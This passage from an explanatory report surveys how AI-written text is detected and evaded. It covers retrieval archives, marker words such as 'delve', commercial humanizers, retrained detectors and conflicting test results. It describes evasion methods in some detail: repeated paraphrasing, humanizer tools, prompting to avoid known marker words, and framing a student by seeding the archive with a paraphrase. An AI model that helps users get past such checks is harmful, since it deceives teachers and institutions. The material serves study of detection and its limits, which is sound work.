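The theorem in the reply also holds only if every sample comes from one source. A student breaks that condition by having a chatbot write only the introduction to an essay, or by using AI for three essays out of eight. Sentences in the same essay also resemble one another in topic and style, so each new one adds less information than the last. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to cover this dependence, which increased the amount of text required.

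The ceiling on detection applies when text is statistically close to human writing, and software that rewrites a chatbot's essay doesn't necessarily produce such text. It may only replace the chatbot's patterns with its own. One detector in Krishna and colleagues' experiment caught 13.5% of GPT-2 XL's original passages but 28.5% of the heavily rewritten ones, which they attributed to the rewritten passages fitting the prompts less well. Most of the other detectors had been built without the rewriter's output in mind, so their failures show only that the text had become different from what they were built to detect, not that it had become humanlike. Wahle and colleagues' models had learned to recognise a text spinner's output by training on it, and over the next three years the main contest was over whether the same would work for AI rewriting.

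To avoid detection, users only need to score below the threshold of whatever detector their institution runs, not imitate human writing perfectly. In 2023, getting below that threshold took little or no work. The year's experiments are therefore good evidence that the available detectors were weak, but much poorer evidence for the conclusion many people drew, that detection was impossible.

### Searching what the model has already written

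Krishna and colleagues proposed a way around the ceiling, which they called retrieval. An AI company could store everything its model writes and let teachers check essays against the store. The ceiling doesn't apply because the search looks for a stored copy of the text rather than a machine-like style, so the method doesn't depend on the chatbot's prose differing from a person's.

The search has to tolerate rewriting, so it looks for the stored text most similar to the essay and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. The researchers compared two measures of similarity: a neural network's estimate of similarity in meaning, and an older, standard search-engine formula that gives credit for shared words, especially rare ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search-engine formula caught 97.8% of heavily rewritten answers from GPT-2 XL, and the neural network caught 87.7%.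 The best other detector in that comparison, the watermark check, caught 55.8%. Even heavy rewriting evidently leaves much of the distinctive vocabulary in place.

A bigger archive holds more texts that resemble a human-written essay by chance, so the researchers tested the search on archives of different sizes. When the archive grew from one million generated passages to 15 million, the share of rewritten passages it caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for those in the style of old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for those in the style of Wikipedia. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT's output in early 2023 would fill about five terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk. Like every method, the search struggled with short texts. It caught fewer than 25% of rewritten passages of 20 words, and detection levelled off at about 50 words.

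Sadasivan and colleagues then tried to defeat the archive search too. It withstood one round of rewriting, but after five rounds its accuracy had fallen from about 100% to below 60%. The rewriting also changed some of the content. Across the five rounds, human raters judged that 70% of the passages preserved the content well, and only about a third received the top mark.

They also found that the archive could incriminate innocent people. Someone who wanted to frame a student could ask the chatbot to paraphrase the student's essay. The company would store the paraphrase, and the student's original would then match it. This worked every time in their tests. A student who asked a chatbot to polish a finished essay would leave the same record. A match would prove that the model had once produced something similar, so the teacher would still have to find out which text came first.

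The inventors took privacy more seriously than any other objection. A search service lets outsiders query a database of everybody's conversations, and by trying different texts they might learn what somebody else had asked about. Krishna and colleagues suggested opening the service only to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of searches and returning only a yes or no. European data protection law also gives people a right to have their data deleted, which a student could use to erase the evidence. The researchers argued that detection was reason enough to override such a request temporarily, but they were computer scientists, and a regulator might disagree. They also pointed out that companies were keeping the text anyway. OpenAI at the time held conversations for 30 days even when users had opted out of having their history saved.

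The harder obstacle is that every company has to take part. Each archive covers one company's models, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used would have to search them all. Searching ten archives, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would wrongly match nearly 10% of honest essays if the errors were independent. A student could also use an open-weight model, which leaves no central record.

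No AI company appears to offer a search of this kind for text as of late 2026. European regulators came closest to asking for one. Under the first draft of the EU code of practice, in December 2025, companies were expected to set up logging or fingerprinting (storing a compact signature of each output) "where necessary", according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The second draft acknowledged privacy concerns about logging, according to the civil-society organisation WITNESS (2026), and the final version made the measure optional. The law firm PLMJ explains that the code treats logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, but not as enough on its own to meet the legal duty. A watermark alone is enough for free-form text. A company that built an archive for essays would therefore have to store them and deal with privacy complaints, and would still have to add the watermark.

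## Words that marked ChatGPT's writing and why they declined, from 2024

Science produces the large amounts of text that Chakraborty and colleagues' argument requires. PubMed, an index of biomedical research, adds about 1.5 million papers a year. In early 2024, researchers began publishing word counts from large collections of papers. They found that "intricate", "showcasing", "delve" and many other words had suddenly become much more common. Anyone could find and delete these words without special software, and within months some of them were becoming rarer.

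### Counting excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method for estimating how many people a pandemic killed, which compares a year's deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to words in 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they projected its 2021–2022 trend forward to 2024 and compared the expected share of abstracts containing the word with the actual share.

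"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in nearly 14 times as many. Earlier surges came from changes in subject matter. "Zika" was 40 times more common than expected in 2017, and the pandemic brought "covid" and "lockdown". In 2024 the researchers counted 454 excess words, compared with 190 at the height of the pandemic. Of the 454, 379 were matters of style, mostly verbs and adjectives, and no new disease or discovery would explain why biomedical researchers all started using words like "showcasing" at once.

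The surplus gives a minimum for AI use. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so if chatbots caused the whole surplus, they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any of several words raises this minimum, because an abstract that lacks one word may contain another. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%, so the researchers estimated a minimum of 13.5% for 2024.

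Two of the same researchers later tightened the calculation. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, pointed out that AI can add a word only to texts that would otherwise lack it. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their collection contained "these", and the earlier trend predicted 33%. AI could have added the word only to the other 67%, so to produce a surplus of 17 points it must have edited at least 17/67 of all abstracts, or about 25%. In general:

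share with AI help ≥ (actual share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

The researchers then chose sets of words so large that nearly every AI-edited paper would contain at least one of the words, which brings the minimum estimate close to the true figure. Using the full texts of biomedical papers published in December 2025, they estimated that 89% were AI-edited. This figure includes any paper in which a chatbot's vocabulary appears, even if the chatbot only polished a few paragraphs.

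These methods measure a whole collection and can't identify who used AI. About 33 of every 50 abstracts containing "these" would have contained it anyway. A rare word is much better evidence. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found "delve" in 0.07% of the papers in Scopus, another large index, in 2022 and in 1.05% in 2024. If AI caused the whole increase, about 14 in 15 of the 2024 papers containing "delve" were written or edited with a chatbot. But a reader who relied on the word would have missed most AI-assisted papers, since nearly 99% of papers didn't contain it. Some authors may also have picked it up from reading other people's AI-assisted prose.

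The method also misses people who edit carefully. For 2024, Kobak and colleagues estimated minimum AI use at about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers who work in a second language have more reason to use a chatbot, but Kobak and colleagues suggested that native speakers may use AI just as often and be better at noticing and removing its odd words.

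### The decline that began in April 2024

In March and April 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published two papers that named words ChatGPT favoured. The first, on peer reviews at AI conferences, listed six, including "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate". The second, on scientific papers, listed "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing".

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked these words month by month in the abstracts of 1,294,653 papers from January 2018 to December 2024. The papers came from arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The average frequency of the words on both lists began to fall in April 2024. "Delve" also fell. It was on neither of Liang's lists, but Geng and Trotta count it among the words that people had singled out by then.

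"Significant" and "additionally" became still more common, while "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, became still rarer. Geng and Trotta had reported this in April 2024, but their paper attracted much less notice than Liang's two papers. When they compared citations on Google Scholar, they found 11 for their paper and 87 and 58 for Liang's.

They concluded that authors were still using chatbots but removing the words that had acquired a bad reputation. They thought authors kept "significant" partly because few people had heard it was a sign of chatbot use and partly because it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. Their data can't show which reason mattered more, and citation counts are only a rough guide to what authors knew in April 2024.

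They also tested whether a chatbot would leave out the known words when asked. They took the first 1,000 papers posted in each year from 2018 to 2025 and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, revise each abstract twice, once freely and once with an instruction to avoid the four words on Liang's second list. The instruction made those words less common but did not eliminate them, so an author who wanted none of them would still have had to check the result.

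Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, did no better at tracking the change. It gave real abstracts about the same average score every year and hardly distinguished the originals from versions that GPT-4o-mini had revised.

### Did authors or models drop the words?

Leiter and colleagues, who reported the decline of "delve" in December 2024, had a different explanation from Geng and Trotta's. They thought the cause was probably GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. If a new model used "delve" less, the word would become less common even if no author was trying to hide AI use.

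Geng and Trotta answered that the fall began in April, before GPT-4o was public, and that the effect of a change of model would have shown up later. This is a good argument against GPT-4o as the first cause, but a weaker one against model changes in general, because companies also adjust their chatbots between named releases. However, GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, still used the listed words when not told to avoid them, so the newer generation had not simply dropped them.

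Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, favour the change of models as the explanation for the decline. They counted 17 published marker words in 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The table shows how often two of them appeared per 10,000 words.

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
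| "underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

They reason that authors avoiding words known to suggest AI use would have avoided all of them, but only some of these words declined. They infer that later models stopped producing "delve" and a few other words while people went on using AI as before.

But authors could easily have treated "underscore" and "delve" differently. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that many authors keep "underscore" because it sounds right in a sentence about the importance of findings, and replace "delve" because it sounds less academic. Kosch and colleagues did not test which words any models produced. Their yearly counts also can't show whether the fall began before or after a particular release. Authors submitted papers for CHI 2024 in September 2023, before Liang's lists appeared, and papers for CHI 2026 long afterwards, so both explanations predict a peak in 2024.

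The size of the decline points more to changes in the models than to authors removing the word themselves. By 2026 "delve" was as rare at CHI as it had been before ChatGPT. For authors to achieve that alone, nearly all those who used a chatbot would have had to know about the word and remove it, in a year with 1,703 papers, while a single model update reaches all its users at once. Most likely, some authors reacted to the publicity in spring 2024 and later models then completed the decline, perhaps because their developers had read the same lists.

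Researchers could test whether "delve" declined because authors removed it or because the models changed. They could give old and new versions of each chatbot the same texts to revise and count the words. If current models still produce "delve" as often as the 2023 versions did, authors must be removing it. Researchers could also check whether "delve" disappeared from papers that were first posted before April 2024 and revised afterwards. A similar decline in AI text that nobody has reason to disguise, such as openly labelled chatbot answers, would point to the models. Comparing the chatbots' original output with what people published would give the most direct evidence, but only the AI companies have that output in bulk.

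### The signs that stayed and the signs that replaced them

Words that rose and then fell are a small minority. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes after 2022 in 14,484 common words across 2.5 million full papers. They found 796 words that surged and 71, including "delve" and "realm", that rose and then dropped. Another 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". They consider the 71 consistent with both explanations.

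The same decline came later in journals, since papers take months to be published. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that many of the terms it tracks first declined in 2025, a year after the decline began on arXiv, while "underscore" kept rising.

Kousha and Thelwall found that, among more than 2.4 million open-access biomedical publications, the share using "underscore" at least once rose from about 3% in 2022 to nearly 30% in 2025. Marker words also appeared together more often. About 7% of the papers that used "delve" in 2022 also used "underscore", compared with 59% in 2024. An author who deleted only "delve" would usually have left other marker words in place.

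Some of the lasting changes are hard for a person to notice in a single abstract. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed nearly 639,000 preprint abstracts up to April 2026. "Delve" and "insight" rose and fell, but "across" kept spreading in all four collections, words kept getting longer, and sentences came to have fewer nested clauses.

The conspicuous em dash was also still spreading. Its use accelerated in all four of Hubarava and Ineichen's collections after ChatGPT's release. Kosch and colleagues, who call it the most quotable sign in this research, counted dashes of every kind at CHI and found that they rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. The increase is based on one year's papers, but it suggests that publicity alone does not make scientists give up a habit,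 even though some students now avoid em dashes in work they wrote themselves.

Newer models have also brought new habits. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) noticed that papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models, were full of statements about what the work did not do. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, they studied the phrase "rather than" and found that it appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.993 times in papers from 2026, about seven times as often.

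For this phrase, they then gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of the same 200 papers from 2019 and had each model write its own version of each paper. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for "delve".

| Who wrote the paper | "rather than" per 1,000 words | Papers containing it |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 60 of 200 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 20 of 200 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 200 of 200 |
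| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 200 of 200 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, used the phrase no more than people had in 2019, but the two later models used it in every paper. Three recent Claude models, tested on a smaller set, also used it in nearly every paper. This change in the models is an obvious source of the change in published papers.

The researchers also checked whether authors were removing "rather than" from their papers. Of the 2026 papers, 793 had more than one usable version on arXiv. In these, the phrase was slightly more common in the latest version than in the first, and its use rose in about as many papers as it fell. Individual authors do remove it, though. Zamaraeva and colleagues used Claude to draft parts of their own paper, then cut ten uses of the phrase that Claude had introduced.

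When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers, it used "rather than" less but "X, not Y" more, so cutting the phrase may not remove the habit of drawing contrasts. The researchers suspect that this habit comes from training on human preferences, in which people compare two chatbot answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. In two collections of such comparisons, raters were more likely to choose an answer that contained "rather than", even after the researchers allowed for length. The phrase seems careful in one answer but becomes tiresome with repetition, and papers in 2026 used it eight times on average. The evidence for this origin is indirect, and an open model that the researchers tested after successive stages of training, including training on preferences, never acquired the habit.

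A phrase that readers associate with AI can make them more suspicious without making them more accurate. Two readers who did not know where passages came from judged those containing "rather than" more likely to be AI-written, but neither could distinguish GPT-written passages from 2019 ones better than chance.

### Wikipedia's list and the tool built from it

Wikipedia's volunteers have to deal with articles that people paste in from chatbots, so one group of them, WikiProject AI Cleanup, compiled a public guide to the signs of AI writing. The Verge reported in January 2026 that the guide includes vague attributions, promotional words such as "breathtaking" and leftover chatbot phrases such as "I hope this helps!"

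Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* asks readers not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because that "could just make detection harder". The signs matter because they may point to problems such as unsupported claims, which remain in the article after someone tidies the wording. Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting AI-generated pages uses only the most objective signs, and the others are not enough on their own to justify quick deletion.

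On 17 January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released a free add-on for Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, that instructs the model to avoid 24 patterns from the Wikipedia editors' list. *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* (Edwards, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 people starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub within two days. Chen wrote that it was "really handy that Wikipedia went and collated a detailed list". The tool's stated purpose was to make text sound more natural and human, which many people want from an editor even when they have nothing to hide.

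Geng and Trotta's experiment suggests that such instructions would reduce the listed signs but probably not eliminate them. Removing the 24 patterns also might not fool a trained classifier, which can use features that no list mentions. Companies that sell humanizers try to evade those classifiers directly. A published list mainly affects human readers, who have to judge a text by what they can see.

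The editors could hardly have kept their list secret, because thousands of volunteers needed to apply the same criteria and contributors deserve to know why their articles were deleted. Students facing an accusation deserve an explanation too. But an explanation that lets an accused person respond also helps others learn what to remove, and helps model developers learn what irritates their users.

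Researchers can estimate AI use more easily across a whole collection of texts, because they can use signs that hardly anyone bothers to hide, such as the word "these". Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate would barely change if every author stopped using "delve". Over time, though, people who read a lot of AI prose may start to write like it, which would make the estimates too high, while people who deliberately avoid its vocabulary would make them too low. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger.

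Those inconspicuous signs are useless for judging an individual essay, because a word like "these" is too ordinary to be evidence against a student. Conspicuous words can be persuasive, but only for a while. In 2024, "delve" was a good reason to suspect that a chatbot had worked on a paper. By 2026, at least in CHI papers, it was no more common than before ChatGPT, and a teacher still looking for it would mostly suspect people who like the word.

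## Commercial humanizers and the detectors retrained to catch them, 2024 to 2026

The paraphrasing tested in experiments in 2023 soon became a commercial product. By 2024, anyone could paste a chatbot's essay into a website and get back a reworded version advertised as able to pass for human writing. Detector companies responded by collecting such text and training their detectors on it. Since January 2025, researchers have repeatedly tested detectors on rewritten text, with results ranging from every text caught to almost none.

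### What humanizers do and how companies sell them

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), three employees of the detector company Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in *DAMAGE*. Some of the tools keep each sentence and replace words with synonyms, much as text spinners did. Others are language models instructed or further trained to sound human, and they reword, add or drop whole sentences. The better tools, mostly language models, kept the tone of the original, but language models also tended to stray further from its content.

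Some humanizers are free and others cost around $20 a month, according to NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*. Shimabukuro (2026), a market overview written with ChatGPT's help, lists one company whose plans start at $9.99 a month for 10,000 words. That is about $1 per 1,000 words, compared with the roughly $32 that online ghostwriters charged.

The sellers mainly advertise to students. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes tutorials all over TikTok and YouTube, only some of them labelled as advertisements. Marketers are also customers, because they publish AI-written blog posts in bulk and worry that search engines will recognise them. Masrour and colleagues found that two of the four most popular writing chatbots in OpenAI's catalogue of custom chatbots passed the user's text to an outside humanizer.

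Some companies, including the firm in Shimabukuro's example, sell both rewriting and detection, and reporters have also pointed to the writing assistant Grammarly. Tech Brew's *The AI writing loop is eating itself*, citing the New York Times, says that Grammarly tells students to use AI "responsibly" while its TikTok advertisements invite them to "choose edits that feel true to you". Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* explains that Grammarly's humanizer and paraphraser both essentially rewrite a text in another tone. Grammarly calls AI detectors "inexact" and says that none can prove whether a person used AI. The company also offers a record of how a document was written, but Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) found that this record could present the humanizer's output as human typing and mention the AI rewriting only in the fine print.

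Sites that both score text for AI use and sell a way to lower the score have an incentive to inflate it. GradPilot's *Do AI Humanizers Actually Work?* cites a March 2026 investigation by the news agency AFP, which found that some pay-to-humanize sites made up their AI scores and flagged a literary classic from 1916 as AI-written.

### Training a detector on rewritten essays

Masrour and colleagues tested whether a detector could learn to recognise humanized text. They trained two classifiers on human writing from before 2022 and on AI texts that matched it in topic and length. For one, called DAMAGE, they added text that had been through the eight best humanizers. This text was only 0.68% of the training data, and they repeated it many times during training.

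Half of this extra material was human writing that they had also put through the humanizers and labelled as human. This trained the classifier to ignore the humanizer's traces and rely on whatever signs of the original author, human or machine, survived the rewriting.

They tested the classifiers on student essays, many of them written by English learners, and on AI essays with the same titles and lengths. The table gives the results at each detector's default threshold. Binoculars is a zero-shot detector.

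| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Classifier trained without humanized text | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| DAMAGE | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

At the default settings, DAMAGE caught far more humanized essays than its counterpart trained without them, but it also flagged about 12 times as many human essays. With every detector set to flag 5% of human essays, DAMAGE caught 98.3% of the humanized essays and its counterpart caught 95.7%. GPTZero caught 60.0%, compared with 99.7% of AI essays that had not been humanized. Most of DAMAGE's lead over its counterpart at the default settings therefore came from flagging more essays of every kind.

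In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 150 of them AI-written, if all 150 students used a humanizer, the ordinary classifier would catch about 110 of them and wrongly flag 2 honest students. DAMAGE would catch 146 and wrongly flag 29. If only 15 of the 150 used a humanizer, DAMAGE would catch about 4 more AI-written essays than the ordinary classifier and wrongly flag 27 more honest students. Whether retraining is worth it depends on how common humanizers are, which a school can't easily find out.

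Training the classifier on all 19 tools worsened this trade-off. It caught 98.9% of humanized essays but flagged 6% of human-written ones. Output from the worst tools was bad training material, possibly because those tools insert typos and clumsy sentences, which real students also write.

The researchers also trained a rewriting model specifically to get past DAMAGE, which still caught 93.2% of the model's output at the default threshold. This is encouraging for detector companies, but it was a single attempt by the people who built the detector, and a humanizer company could keep trying.

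### Experienced readers

Some people can recognise humanized text without software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* by giving paid readers batches of 60 articles, each under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a chatbot wrote the other half under the same headlines.

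Four readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing did no better than chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged just over half of the human ones, but were still confident. Five others, who often used chatbots to write or edit, caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

These five then read four more batches of articles. For the last and hardest batch, the researchers asked the readers which signs they looked for and had o1-pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, write articles that avoided those signs. This method imitates a humanizer but isn't a commercial product. The table shows how the readers and the software did on that batch.

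| Who judged the articles | Humanized articles caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram, with its setting for humanized text | 96.7% | 10.0% |
| Pangram, standard setting | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| GPTZero | 46.7% | 3.3% |
| Binoculars | 6.7% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on 30 articles, so a single article changes it by more than three points. The gap between the readers and Pangram could therefore be due to chance, but their gap with GPTZero is too large for that.

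A single reader is much less reliable than five. One of the five caught none of the humanized articles, because that reader took contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The others noticed different signs, such as quotations that all sounded alike, or sources introduced as "Dr." and "Prof." more often than journalists do. Very few schools could assemble such a panel for every essay. Each reader cost $865 for 300 articles, so five cost about $14 an article. That could be reasonable for a disciplinary hearing, where the panel would also give reasons that the student could dispute.

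### One humanizer, four detectors and Turnitin's update

In August 2025, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas published *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, which compares Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source classifier. They took 1,992 human texts, from short restaurant reviews to excerpts from novels, and had four current language models write a counterpart to each. For the main comparison, they set each detector's threshold to the value that best separated the human texts from the AI ones.

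They then ran all of the nearly 8,000 AI texts through one commercial humanizer. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any combination of genre and language model, and missed none of the novel excerpts or résumés. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, and usually more than half.

The same month, Turnitin added "bypasser detection" to its AI detector. Kelly, in *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools*, reports that the software now looks for text that a humanizer may have modified as well as text that a chatbot probably wrote, and that it works only in English. Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said the company had updated the software to detect "leading AI bypasser modifications". The announcement gave no error rates, so teachers could not tell how many humanized essays the software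 would catch or how many honest ones it would flag.

Turnitin had earlier released an update aimed at chatbot text that students had run through word spinners, according to The Gator, a student newspaper. A user named Cutler, whom the newspaper quoted, had still fooled Turnitin easily with several humanizers.

According to GradPilot, Turnitin's report now separates text that is "AI-generated" from text that is AI-generated and then AI-paraphrased. The second label is more damaging to a student, because an integrity office may read it as proof of intent to deceive. It also rests on a finer distinction than the first. For both reasons, it ought to come with a published error rate.

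### Tests in 2026

Lightly rewriting AI text can make it easier to detect. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (*Detecting the Machine*, March 2026) had a small open-weight model rewrite 200 AI-written answers from each of two collections, first lightly and then heavily. They used five trained classifiers to compare the results with 200 human answers from the same collection. After the light rewriting, the classifiers mostly separated the AI answers from the human ones better than before. The researchers think the small model added its own patterns to ChatGPT's. They write that detection improved without exception, but in their own results one classifier's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951.

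Heavy rewriting helped answers evade detection, but only partly. The same classifier caught 99.5% of the original answers and 67.5% of the heavily rewritten ones. The most resistant classifier's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.962. The experiment included no commercial humanizer, so it shows only what one user could do with a cheap, small model.

Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Triospect*, reasoned that a humanizer changes the wording of an essay but keeps its ideas. Their software has a language model produce a plain summary of the text, which removes most of the style, and a second version that keeps the style but removes most of the content. It then runs an existing zero-shot detector on the original and both versions and combines the three scores. On a collection of 16,000 texts, whose rewritten part included human edits and the output of commercial tools, this raised the AUROC by 22.3%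 over a strong existing method. However, a student who took an outline from a chatbot and wrote every sentence personally, which many schools would allow, might also score as AI.

The worst result for detectors came in August 2026. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They had a Google model make three versions of each: two revisions of the author's abstract and one new abstract written from the article. They ran everything through one commercial humanizer and counted a text as flagged if a detector scored it at 0.50 or more.

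Before humanization, Pangram missed 13.5% to 19.4% of the AI versions, depending on the period, and GPTZero missed 38.4% to 44.2%. Afterwards, Pangram missed 96.6% to 98.5% and GPTZero missed about 96%. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from before ChatGPT.

Karr and colleagues point out an injustice in these numbers. When the model had only revised an author's own abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones. A person who had a chatbot write the whole abstract and then used the humanizer would nearly always have passed. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because the model was told to do real rewriting, which many journals would not call polishing. When Saha and colleagues asked only for improvements to grammar and flow, Pangram flagged about 3% of the polished reviews. Either way, it is hard to defend a result in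 which the people who take the most trouble to hide AI use are the least likely to be caught.

### What rewriting does to the facts

Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still meant the same thing. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked this in part for the output of 11 commercial humanizers in *Humanized but Still True?*, published in November 2026. Their audit drew on a public leaderboard that gives every tool the same 33 AI-written texts to rewrite, including essays, business emails, marketing copy and news articles, and changes the texts from month to month. A program checked each rewrite against its original for numbers, dates, names and anything in quotation marks.

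The October round produced 363 rewritten texts, and the leaderboard listed scores for them from seven commercial detectors. On average, these detectors put the probability that a tool's output was human at 0.13 for the weakest tool and 0.96 for the strongest.

Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one number, name or quoted phrase. The tools changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts, depending on the tool. Because the sample is small, a tool that altered 7 of the 20 could have a true rate anywhere from 18% to 57%. In the September round, which used different texts, the rates were 19% to 50%.

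Much of the damage was to quotations. No tool kept more than 4 of the 15 quoted phrases word for word. Nine of the 15 were things like sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion, or the term "discretionary time off", rather than reported speech, and rewording a sample sentence doesn't make it false. The other six were statements by named people in news articles, so rewording them misquotes someone. When Wang and colleagues counted only changes to numbers and names, the tools altered between 11% and 58% of texts, and 10 of the 11 tools still altered at least 20%.

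The audit's validation relied on AI systems and no human readers, and in one check about one in six flagged changes turned out not to be real changes. The program also misses real errors. When one tool turned advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before", the program counted the detail as kept because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

The data don't show whether users must choose between evading detectors and keeping their content accurate. The correlation between keeping details and evading detection was −0.46, with a margin of error from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no correlation. Tools can also introduce errors without evading detection well. The two tools that evaded worst altered details in 55% and 45% of texts, compared with 65% for the one that evaded best.

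Humanizers also make the writing worse. When Masrour and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more fluent of an original passage and its humanized version, it chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best group of tools and under 3% for the worst. Some of those tools inserted invented citations or a row of question marks. A teacher who reads the essay closely may notice these errors even if a detector doesn't flag the essay, and a false citation is easier to prove than AI use.

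### Why the results disagree

Four of these tests ran both Pangram's technology and GPTZero on humanized text. Across the four, the share of that text Pangram caught fell from nearly all to almost none.

| Test | Humanized text | Caught by Pangram | Caught by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues, January 2025 | Student essays, several tools | 97.5% (DAMAGE) | 34.5% |
| Russell and colleagues, January 2025 | Magazine and news articles, o1-pro | 90.0% | 46.7% |
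| Jabarian and Imas, August 2025 | Six genres, one tool | 95–100% | 23–74% |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | Research abstracts, one tool | 1.5–3.4% | about 4% |

GPTZero's detection rate depends heavily on its threshold. On the same essays, it caught 34.5% at its default setting and 60.0% when Masrour and colleagues let it flag 5% of human writers. Researchers also count verdicts differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026, treats "Mixed" as a miss, while a study that uses a score of 0.50 as its cut-off might count the same document as caught. But the threshold can't explain the August 2026 result for Pangram. Its average score on the recent abstracts after humanizing was 0.03 to 0.04, so moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.40 would have changed little.

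Length can't explain the difference either. Short texts are harder to classify, and Pangram did worse on reviews than on novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's test. But it still caught at least 95% of the humanized product reviews, whose originals averaged about 80 words. The abstracts averaged 229 words after humanizing, and nearly all went undetected.

The kind of source text probably explains part of the gap. Abstracts are formal and dense, and two of the three AI versions in the August study began as a person's own abstract, which makes them harder to classify than fully AI-written text. But Pangram caught over 97% of the fully AI-written abstracts before humanizing, and it caught so few texts afterwards that the great majority of the fully AI-written ones must have escaped too. Some detectors are also more sensitive to genre than others. Wang and colleagues found that two zero-shot detectors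 did worse than chance on AI rewrites of 2026 government prose, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. In a small pilot with the leaderboard's essays and emails, the same two scored 0.80 and 0.84.

The remaining difference between the studies is their dates. Between August 2025 and August 2026 both the detectors and the humanizers changed, and the researchers used different humanizers. The most likely explanation for the collapse is that the tool in the later study had an update that Pangram and GPTZero had not yet trained on. In support of this, that tool has the same brand name as the weakest one in the November audit, whose output the seven detectors scored at 0.13. Either something changed in the meantime, or the leaderboard's detectors, texts and settings put the tool at a disadvantage. Either way, neither figure describes humanizers in general.

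Much of this literature has commercial ties. Pangram's staff wrote *DAMAGE*, which shows a rival doing badly. GPTZero has published a test in which its detector catches more than 90% of the output of every paraphrasing model tried, ahead of Pangram and Originality.ai, and it gives an example that Pangram labeled human. Both companies may be reporting honestly but choosing tools, texts and dates that favor their latest versions. Free access to detectors is a weaker influence. Russell and colleagues received credits from Pangram and GPTZero. Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for access to its detector, but they still published the worst result it has had. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest, and their 2025 findings broadly agree with those of Pangram's own staff.

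A school that looks only at a detector's headline accuracy on plain AI text learns little about how well it catches students who try to hide their AI use. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed at most 0.7% of texts that a model wrote from a simple instruction, The Decoder reports. They missed many more when the model imitated a particular author's style, even without a humanizer.

### The retraining cycle

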